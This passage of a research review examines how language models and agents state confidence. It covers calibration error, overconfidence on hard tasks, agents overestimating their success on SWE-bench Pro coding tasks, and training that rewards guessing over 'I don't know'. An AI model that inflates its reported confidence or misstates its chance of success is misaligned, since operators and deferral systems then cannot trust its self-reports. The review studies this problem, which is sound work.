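On these unknowable questions, the strongest models were underconfident at the lowest confidence level. They usually reported 25%, the probability of guessing correctly among four options, but were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories, and its accuracy stayed close to its confidence across the scale, with an ECE of 0.069. GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.067, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.053.

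Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model (ECE 0.344), had the opposite problem to GPT-4o in the yes-or-no experiment. It reported confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its accuracy differed little between the two. Its gradient was therefore near zero, and it was most overconfident when its stated confidence was highest.

The prompt probably helped at the low end. ffrench-Constant and colleagues told the models that 25 means guessing at random among the four options, which gave them a correct number to report when they knew nothing. Sun and colleagues did not tell their models that 50% means a guess. The benchmark also made it unusually obvious when a question could not be answered, whereas a model may not recognize a gap in its knowledge of an obscure historical figure.

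In earlier results, calibration also depended heavily on the question format. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.450 when it produced the answer itself and 0.037 when it chose from four options. The options also made the questions easier, raising its accuracy from 35% to 73%. The smaller models were most overconfident when they reported 80% to 100% confidence, and models that reported 20% to 40% sometimes underestimated their accuracy.

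The pattern has therefore persisted into 2026 in at least one realistic test, mainly as a sharp fall in accuracy when stated confidence drops from the 90s to the 80s. The evidence does not show that overconfidence keeps growing as stated confidence falls further, and the best models can be underconfident when they report very low confidence.

### Errors made with high confidence

Most errors can occur at high confidence even when the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger at low confidence. With the full folder, the models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* were wrong on 15% of answers in the top band (86 of 564) and 59% of those between 60 and 79 (23 of 39). A system that flags only low-confidence answers would miss the 86 errors in the top band.

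Some high-confidence errors occur even when the model can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected factual questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts. They then put a short passage before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the model's wrong answers. These *hallucinations*, or plausible but false statements, do not come from missing knowledge.

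The researchers measured certainty from token probabilities and from how much the meaning varied across repeated samples. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations still scored above that threshold. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models and measures.

These errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that models made after two different introductory passages. For a Llama model on one set of trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen groups of hallucinations. Training to follow instructions made the overconfidence worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-trained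 version's had a probability of 0.9 or more.

This result is good evidence that a confidence threshold cannot catch every error. It does not show that overconfidence is greatest at high certainty, because the percentages describe only wrong answers. Right answers were more certain than hallucinations overall in these experiments. The researchers used models with at most 27 billion parameters and did not ask them to state their confidence, so the results may not carry over to the stated confidence of larger models.

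Akimitsu's economics exam has a similar limitation. The paper concludes that misleading details reduce accuracy most where a model is most confident, but it uses the models' difficulty ratings as its measure of confidence. Adding an irrelevant passage reduced accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on the problems the models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those rated hardest.

Part of that difference exists because a model cannot lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. Models failed every attempt at the original version of 42% of the problems they rated hardest and 14% of those they rated easiest. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model had solved less than a fifth of the time, the link between rated difficulty and damage was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

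Even with the misleading passage, the models did worst on the problems they had rated hardest, answering 32% of them correctly, compared with 49% of those they had rated easiest. Without the passage, the figures were 38% and 67%. The passage therefore made the ratings less useful for predicting which problems a model would get right, mostly by adding errors on the problems rated easiest.

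## Overconfidence on hard tasks

In nearly every study that compares easy tasks with hard ones, models are more overconfident on the hard ones, and in some studies they are underconfident on the easy ones. Sorting answers by difficulty also gives more consistent results than sorting them by stated confidence. The size of the hard-easy effect varies by model, with some lowering their confidence almost as fast as their accuracy falls and others hardly lowering it.

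The psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described people's overconfidence on hard tasks in 1977, long before anyone measured it in language models. Michael and colleagues looked for the same effect in eleven models. They favor a statistical explanation, that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and therefore changes less than accuracy does.

### Eleven models and six question sets

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six are chat models. Across six question sets, they reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the published results for each set by its number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, the same nine-point gap.

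| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval (guesses at age of death) | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

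*Each row averages the eleven models. The gaps come from unrounded figures.*

On the two easiest sets, every model was underconfident except Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest. Unlike the other sets, HaluEval has the models judge answers supplied by someone else, about half of which are false. Its gap means that the models overestimated how likely those answers were to be correct.

The logic puzzles were easy for some models and very hard for others. Four models solved about 96% of them and reported 94% confidence, while the other seven solved 37% and still reported 78%. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the groups, but confidence differed by only 16. The sample is small, however, because the analysis included only the 86 of 230 puzzles that every model answered in a usable form.

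The question sets also differ in answer format, not just difficulty. Models gave a single confidence number for each trivia question, but for reading comprehension they had to divide 100% among four options. This may be why they were less confident on the reading questions than on the trivia, even though they got more of them right.

### LifeEval

LifeEval, the lifespan test introduced earlier, avoids this problem by keeping the type of question the same and varying the difficulty, mainly by changing the allowed margin of error.

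The true probability of a successful guess follows from the life tables. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. If a person has already reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years succeeds with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and the sum adds the chances of dying at each age within the margin. The researchers define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess could reach.

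The models' guesses were good, but their confidence varied. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models reached 53% to 55%. At the one-year margin, models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. At the twenty-year margin, they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%. From the one-year to the twenty-year margin, the true probability rose by 82 points and average confidence rose by 46.

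To compare models, Michael and colleagues calculated a coefficient for how fast each model's overconfidence grows with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and 1 means roughly that confidence does not respond to difficulty.

| Model | Type | Difficulty coefficient | Responses with strong evidence of recalled life tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 72% |
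| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0% |

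The coefficient averages 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models, so when a question became 10 points harder, confidence fell by about 8 points in reasoning models and about 3 in chat models.

This comparison calls for caution because some models seem to have memorized the life tables, which are public (last column). Michael and colleagues used another AI model to search the responses for specific table values, and found them most often in three of the reasoning models. Memorization cannot explain the whole difference, because the two Claude Sonnet models almost never used such values and still responded to difficulty much better than most chat models. When the researchers excluded every response with any sign of recall, the averages were 0.197 and 0.728. For o3, however, only 36 responses remained, and its coefficient rose to 0.412.

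A deferral system could still use the average model's confidence here, since 34% would fall below most thresholds. But Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty, so a system with a 70% threshold would accept most of its one-year guesses, even though about nine in ten would be wrong.

### School questions, expert questions and newer benchmarks

Language models may adjust their confidence to difficulty less than people do. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models from 2024 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% on the high school questions to 49% on the expert ones, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 12 points to 37. Its confidence therefore fell less than half as much as its accuracy. The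 confidence of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet barely changed across the three levels.

The comparison with people is approximate. The human results come from a 2008 experiment by Moore and Healy, whose questions Xu and colleagues could not obtain. School level is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, did slightly better on college physics than on high school physics.

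Calibration depended heavily on how Xu and colleagues asked for confidence. In one version, they showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. This reduced GPT-4o's ECE on expert chemistry from 48.5 points to 16.1. The same method could worsen calibration on easy questions. Llama 3's ECE on college biology rose from 1.4 points to 17.1, probably because the model became underconfident.

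Newer models show the same effect. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested twelve models on 38 tasks in areas such as coding, math and translation. The standard tasks came from an older benchmark, and the hard ones from benchmarks that challenge leading models. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The gap was larger on hard tasks for every model, including these four:

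| Model | Gap on standard tasks | Gap on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | +10.8 points | +37.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 points | +19.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 points | +33.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.2 points | +34.0 points |

The exact gaps depend on how the ratings translate into probabilities, since a rating of 8 out of 10 is not quite the same as an 80% chance of being right. The increase is harder to dismiss because the models used the same scale for both groups.

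A model can be overconfident on hard tasks and still rank them well by how likely it is to fail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked models for ratings other than confidence, such as how much effort a task had taken, and effort often predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the most informative rating in each case, they found no significant effect of difficulty on AUROC across all tasks. Among reasoning tasks alone, failures were easier to predict on the easier tasks. Akimitsu found that models could identify the hardest economics problems as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success rate.

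Some models also make little use of the chance to decline. Gemini 3 Flash got 52.4% of hard questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 52.5% of the ones it chose to answer when it could abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved more, from 28.2% to 32.2%, and to 39.4% when the prompt told it to consider the effort required before deciding.

### Coding tasks that agents usually fail

Agents also overestimate their chance of success on long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems. A typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files.

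Three models attempted the tasks. For each model, separate agents built on it estimated the chance of success. They could read the code but not run or change it. One made its estimate before the work began, and another judged the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). A third also judged the patch, but its prompt told it to search for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
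|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

*The estimates before the work and after a search for bugs are the success rate plus the published overconfidence gap.*

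All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates ranked the tasks only slightly better than chance. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely distinguish one task from another.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks a little better than those made after it, even though the reviewing agent had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent too optimistic. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it was hard to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the patch failed.

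The difference could still be due to chance, because one model had only 22 successes in the sample. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after.

Kaddour and colleagues also report that 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 0.7, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3. They call this a striking asymmetry, but because the estimates are grouped by outcome, it shows only how often failed tasks had confident estimates.

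This study supports the worry about deferral more directly than LifeEval does, because it finds both large overconfidence and poor ranking. But all its tasks come from one difficult benchmark, so it cannot show that either problem is worse on hard tasks than on easy ones.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares an easier benchmark with a harder one. The agents carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, and predicted their success from the task description alone.

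| Model | Success, easier set | Success, harder set | Gap, easier set | Gap, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 62% | +13 points | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 32% | +22 points | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 22% | +38 points | +41 points |

The gap between predicted and actual success grew for every model, but only by 2 or 3 points, while success rates fell by 10 to 24 points. The models' predictions therefore fell by roughly 80% to 90% as much as their success rates did. Overconfidence varied far more between models than between benchmarks. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

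### Whether a search for bugs adds information

In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates and improved calibration. The prompt might have lowered every estimate by a similar amount, which helps when estimates are too high. Or it might have lowered estimates more for bad patches, which would also make the agent better at ranking good patches above bad ones.

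To find out, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on successful and failed tasks.

| Model | Fall on successful tasks | Fall on failed tasks | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search for bugs lowered all the estimates and added no useful information. For the other two models, it seems to have helped separate good patches from bad ones, but neither result is statistically significant. The search more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52.

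If all the estimates are too high by a similar amount, recalibrating them takes less effort. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw estimates into observed success rates. It reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while the ECE with the search for bugs was 0.30.

Recalibration would not fix the weak ranking, however, so it would move most estimates close to 35%, the overall success rate. An operator would learn that the agent usually fails, but not which tasks to give to a person.

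Asking several models does not necessarily help either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models searched for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Confidence while the work continues

An agent's confidence can change as it works, which matters for deciding when to escalate. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for confidence estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%.

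The falling estimates were a poor guide to which tasks would fail. Average confidence levels on successful and failed tasks stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). If the agent had to call a person whenever its estimate dropped below 50%, it would probably interrupt most successful attempts along with the failures. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

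An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found the opposite trend. It asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Their ranking then worsened as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail.

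Differences in method may explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues got confidence estimates from the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues got them from a separate agent prompted to look for signs of confusion. The studies also used different models and tasks. An operator who wants to use changes in confidence as a warning would have to test them on the system in question.

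Confidence can be much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones at the end of a long task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. Across three benchmarks, the models answered between 32% and 50% of the questions correctly. Stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, far higher than in the coding study. Halfway through the task, no confidence score had an average AUROC above 0.60.

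Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to the agent changing its approach. On the benchmark with the longest searches, the agent abandoned its approach at least once in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times on average. Low confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the final answer if the agent is about to drop that line. Li and colleagues recommend using confidence at the end to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than intervening partway through.

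Hard tasks do not always produce poor ranking. The research agents may have had an advantage because they could check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, while the agents reviewing code could not run it.

### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models become more realistic after seeing their own failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. They chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

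Every model continued to predict success more than half the time, even when shown its earlier failures. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer offers. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of its offers. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned almost nothing.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their losses came mostly from overconfidence. The experiment also shows that a model can choose better which tasks to accept without getting much better at ranking them. Being more selective helps as long as the ranking is somewhat better than chance.

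### Incomplete questions

A question can also be hard because something is missing from it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Confidence Fails*, using five models and 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

In one experiment, researchers added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete or ambiguous. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's mean confidence only from 81% to 80%, and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model should also have kept its confidence about the same, because no details had been removed and accuracy hardly changed.

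In the other experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing that option counted as abstaining.

| Model | Mean confidence, original questions | Mean confidence, correct option removed | Abstained | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 87% | 37% | 42% |
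| Mistral 7B | 99% | 100% | 24% | 76% |

*High confidence means about 80% or more. The last column is a share of all questions.*

GPT-5 abstained less often than the other models in the table, but its lower confidence would still be useful to a deferral system. It chose a wrong option on 81% of the questions and was highly confident on only 19%. Deferring answers below 80% confidence would therefore catch about three-quarters of its wrong answers, but less than a third of GPT-4o's. It would probably also defer many of GPT-5's correct answers, because the model's confidence averaged only 81% on the original questions.

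Measured overconfidence also depends on the type of confidence score. For Llama 3 8B, the fifth model, stated confidence averaged 97% after the researchers removed the correct option, but token probability averaged only 28%.

This experiment is an imperfect test of missing clinical information because it kept all the patient's details. A model that knew the right answer might reasonably conclude that the information was sufficient and the options were wrong. The earlier experiment by Sadi and colleagues, which deleted the main reference from factual questions, is closer to an incomplete request.

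A single confidence number may not show why an agent is uncertain. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent asked to "find me a shirt". Its confidence might be low because many shirts look suitable, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the customer has not given a size, in which case it should ask.

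Matsnev had agents separately report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. The agents were tested on simulated shopping and household tasks, where half the requests lacked important details. On the household tasks, using two numbers instead of a single confidence score improved the agents' decisions about when to ask by 73%, as measured by F1, which penalizes both unnecessary questions and missed ones.

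## Why confidence falls too little

As tasks get harder, models' confidence usually falls less than their accuracy. The proposed explanations are random error in reported confidence, gaps in knowledge that a model cannot detect, training that rewards guessing, a model's extra confidence in its own answers, and how researchers ask for confidence. Most of these could explain overconfidence on hard tasks, but fewer could explain why a model would be most overconfident when its stated confidence is lowest.

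### Random error

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that random error in people's reports can make accurate judgments look overconfident when they are grouped by stated confidence, and too cautious when they are grouped by true probability.

Suppose someone answering two-choice questions has an accurate sense of their chances, but every number they report is off by a random amount. Some of their 100% reports should have been 80% or 90%, so they are right less than 100% of the time when they report 100%. They are also right more than half the time when they report 50%, because some of those reports should have been 60%. Juslin and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the calibration curve around its midpoint. Their error model matched the curve from almost 40,000 responses to within about 3 percentage points.

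The people Sun and colleagues tested fit this description, since they were overconfident when completely sure and slightly underconfident at 50%. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, which random error alone cannot explain.

### Random error combined with compression

*Compression* means that confidence varies less than the true chance of being right. A simple model shows how it interacts with random error. Let $t$ be the true chance that an answer is right, and let $s$ be its standard deviation across questions. Reported confidence is

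$$c = a + b\,t + e.$$

Here $a$ is a constant, and $b$ is how much confidence changes per unit change in the true chance. Confidence responds fully when $b$ is 1 and is compressed when $b$ is between 0 and 1. The random error $e$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $n$, and is unrelated to $t$.

The confidence gradient is the covariance of correctness and confidence divided by the variance of confidence:

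$$\text{gradient} = \frac{b\,s^2}{b^2 s^2 + n^2}.$$

This is above 1 only if $n^2 < b(1-b)\,s^2$. Without compression ($b = 1$), the right-hand side is zero, so unbiased random error alone cannot make a model most overconfident when it is least sure. Large errors also rule the pattern out, because $b(1-b)$ is at most one quarter and so $n$ must be less than half of $s$.

For example, if $b = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, confidence falls by only 2 points for every 10-point fall in the true chance, which has a standard deviation of 20 points.

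| Random error ($n$) | Gradient | Overconfidence is greatest when stated confidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.00 | lowest |
| 5 points | 1.95 | lowest |
| 8 points | 1.00 | the same at every level |
| 10 points | 0.69 | highest |

The compression is the same in every row, but when answers are sorted by stated confidence, it looks worst at low confidence if reports are steady and at high confidence if they are noisy. Sorting by the true chance of being correct averages out the random errors, so in all four rows the overconfidence gap grows by 8 points for every 10-point fall in that chance. This may be why studies that sort answers by difficulty agree with each other more than studies that sort by stated confidence.

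The formula also gives a rough comparison between GPT-4o and people. If the true chance has a standard deviation of 20 points for both, the published gradients and spreads from Sun and colleagues imply these values:

| | Spread of confidence | Gradient | Response to true chance ($b$) | Random error ($n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, confidence in the answer | 5.3 points | 2.57 | 0.18 | 4 points |
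| GPT-4o, facts × reasoning | 8.3 points | 1.54 | 0.27 | 6 points |
| People | 20 points | 0.52 | 0.52 | 17 points |

On these estimates, GPT-4o's confidence responds much less than people's to the true chance of being right, but it is also far steadier, which is why its gradient is above 1. If the assumed spread is 15 or 25 points, the implied error is still 2 to 4 points for GPT-4o, compared with 14 to 18 for people. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o's reports cluster near 100%, where a straight-line model fits poorly, and people's errors include differences in how individuals use the scale.

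Sun and colleagues also repeated the test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Fewer than 2% of answers changed in each repetition, and confidence was nearly identical. This rules out much variation between runs, but the model's confidence could still be wrong in other ways. For example, a familiar name might raise confidence without improving accuracy. Measuring such errors would require asking the same question in different words.

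### Compression without miscalibration

Compressing confidence toward the average can be the right response to poor evidence. If a model has only a weak clue about whether its answer is correct, its best estimate is close to its usual success rate, adjusted slightly for the clue. That estimate will be too high for most hard questions and too low for most easy ones, but among answers given the same confidence, the share that are correct will still match that confidence.

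In the formula, this is the case where $n^2$ equals $b(1-b)\,s^2$ and the gradient is 1. A gradient above 1 therefore means confidence responds too little even to the evidence the model is using. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) makes a related argument that people's uncertainty about their own ability can by itself produce a hard-easy effect.

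The hard-easy effect is weak evidence for any particular explanation, because almost every kind of judge will show it. Merkle proves this in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, and the result holds across a series of tests even for a judge who is perfectly calibrated on each question. For two-choice questions whose true chances range evenly from 50% to 100%, the effect appears whenever the variance of the random error is below 0.167. Estimates for people are well below that threshold, between 0.015 and 0.03, which correspond to standard deviations of about 12 to 17 percentage points.

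LifeEval is a stronger test because its true probabilities are known. Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation for the hard-easy effect, but random error in the reports cannot explain their LifeEval results. At the one-year margin, such errors should average out and leave mean confidence near the true 9.6%. Large errors would raise the average a little because confidence cannot go below zero, but even errors of 17 points would raise it only to about 13%. The models averaged 34.2%, so most of the compression must arise before the model reports a number, or in how it chooses one.

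### Gaps the model cannot detect

Sun and colleagues attribute their result to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who perform worst at a task tend to overestimate their performance the most. The usual explanation is that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn’t*, notes that the most common criticism is that regression toward the mean could produce the same pattern.

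Sun and colleagues write that a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realize that they know little about Roman history. They argue that a language model has no mechanism for detecting that other Roman figures are missing from its training data. It selects the answer that best fits what it has learned and estimates that answer's accuracy on the same basis, so the estimate gets worse as questions move further from what it has learned.

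The steep gradient is evidence against this explanation. If GPT-4o had no information about the gaps in its knowledge, it would be equally confident on questions it could and could not answer, and its gradient would be near zero. Instead, small drops in its confidence went with large drops in accuracy. The models were also more confident in the facts they listed when those facts were closer to the ones the question required. The models seem to have had some information about their gaps but adjusted their confidence too little.

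Missing knowledge does not have to cause overconfidence either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study errors that arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. They expect the resulting *base model* to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text. Yet base models are often well calibrated. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can be calibrated by giving each date a probability of about 1 in 365.

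The explanation is more convincing when a model relies on a misleading rule. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 usually assigned it to an adult. Their overall accuracy was close to chance, but they reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers.

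A model that treats formal writing as a sign of age has no cue to lower its confidence when a teenager writes formally. But the study used only three texts, all deliberately contrary to the stereotype, so it cannot show how often this happens. Not every model was overconfident. In the basic version of the test, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported only 67% confidence.

### Training that rewards guessing

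After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to judge the resulting models encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one could give partial credit.

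This incentive would affect uncertain answers most. When a model is almost sure, the honest response also scores highest, but when it is unsure, the honest response might be to decline, while guessing would maximize the score.

But this argument is mostly about whether a model answers, and less about the confidence it reports. A grader that ignores stated confidence gives the same answer the same credit whether the model reports 90% or 20%. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, if a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. If incentives cause the guessing, models trained under such rules should abstain more on uncertain questions, even if their stated confidence does not improve.

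### Reward optimization

The training method may also distort token probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that score well. If the answer is yes in 60% of the examples for a question, supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of yes toward 60%. Reinforcement learning pushes it toward 100%, because always choosing the more successful answer earns the highest score.

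The same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained on identical data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favors those that beat the group's average; and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last two columns show the overconfidence gap in the least confident tenth of answers on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and TriviaQA (open-ended trivia).

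| | ECE | AUROC | Lowest tenth, BoolQ | Lowest tenth, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.163 | 0.806 | +38.9 points | −16.5 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 | +2.6 points | +6.6 points |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | +37.2 points | −14.4 points |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | +38.8 points | −13.9 points |

*ECE and AUROC are averages over seven tasks.*

On BoolQ, the original model was most overconfident when it was least sure, and its confidence nearly matched its accuracy in the most confident tenth of answers. On TriviaQA, it was underconfident in its lowest-ranked answers, giving almost no chance to answers that were right 16.5% of the time. For answers ranked a little higher, it gave 98% confidence but was right only 34% of the time. Its scores had moved toward the extremes, which is the opposite of compression.

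The choice of score probably explains why the two tests differ. The BoolQ score is the probability of the chosen label, which cannot fall below 50% because there are only two labels. The TriviaQA score is the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, which can fall to zero. The same training can therefore leave a model overconfident or underconfident at the low end, depending on the score.

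Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but both methods slightly lowered the ECE. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than of what damaged it. Other studies disagree about GRPO's effect. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that ranking gets steadily worse during GRPO as accuracy improves. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO leaves confidence largely unchanged, with most scores near 1.

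These results concern probabilities inside the model. For stated confidence, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence after GRPO. Rewarding accurate confidence during training does not automatically fix this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence values it produces during such training. If it almost never gives 40% as its confidence, training has few chances to reward it for doing so.

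Comparing base models with their instruction-trained versions gives better evidence about cause. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this for six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When they measured confidence from token probabilities, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the trained ones in their usual chat format. When they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the trained ones. Instruction training made calibration worse on both measures, but stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models.

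### Extra confidence in the model's own answers

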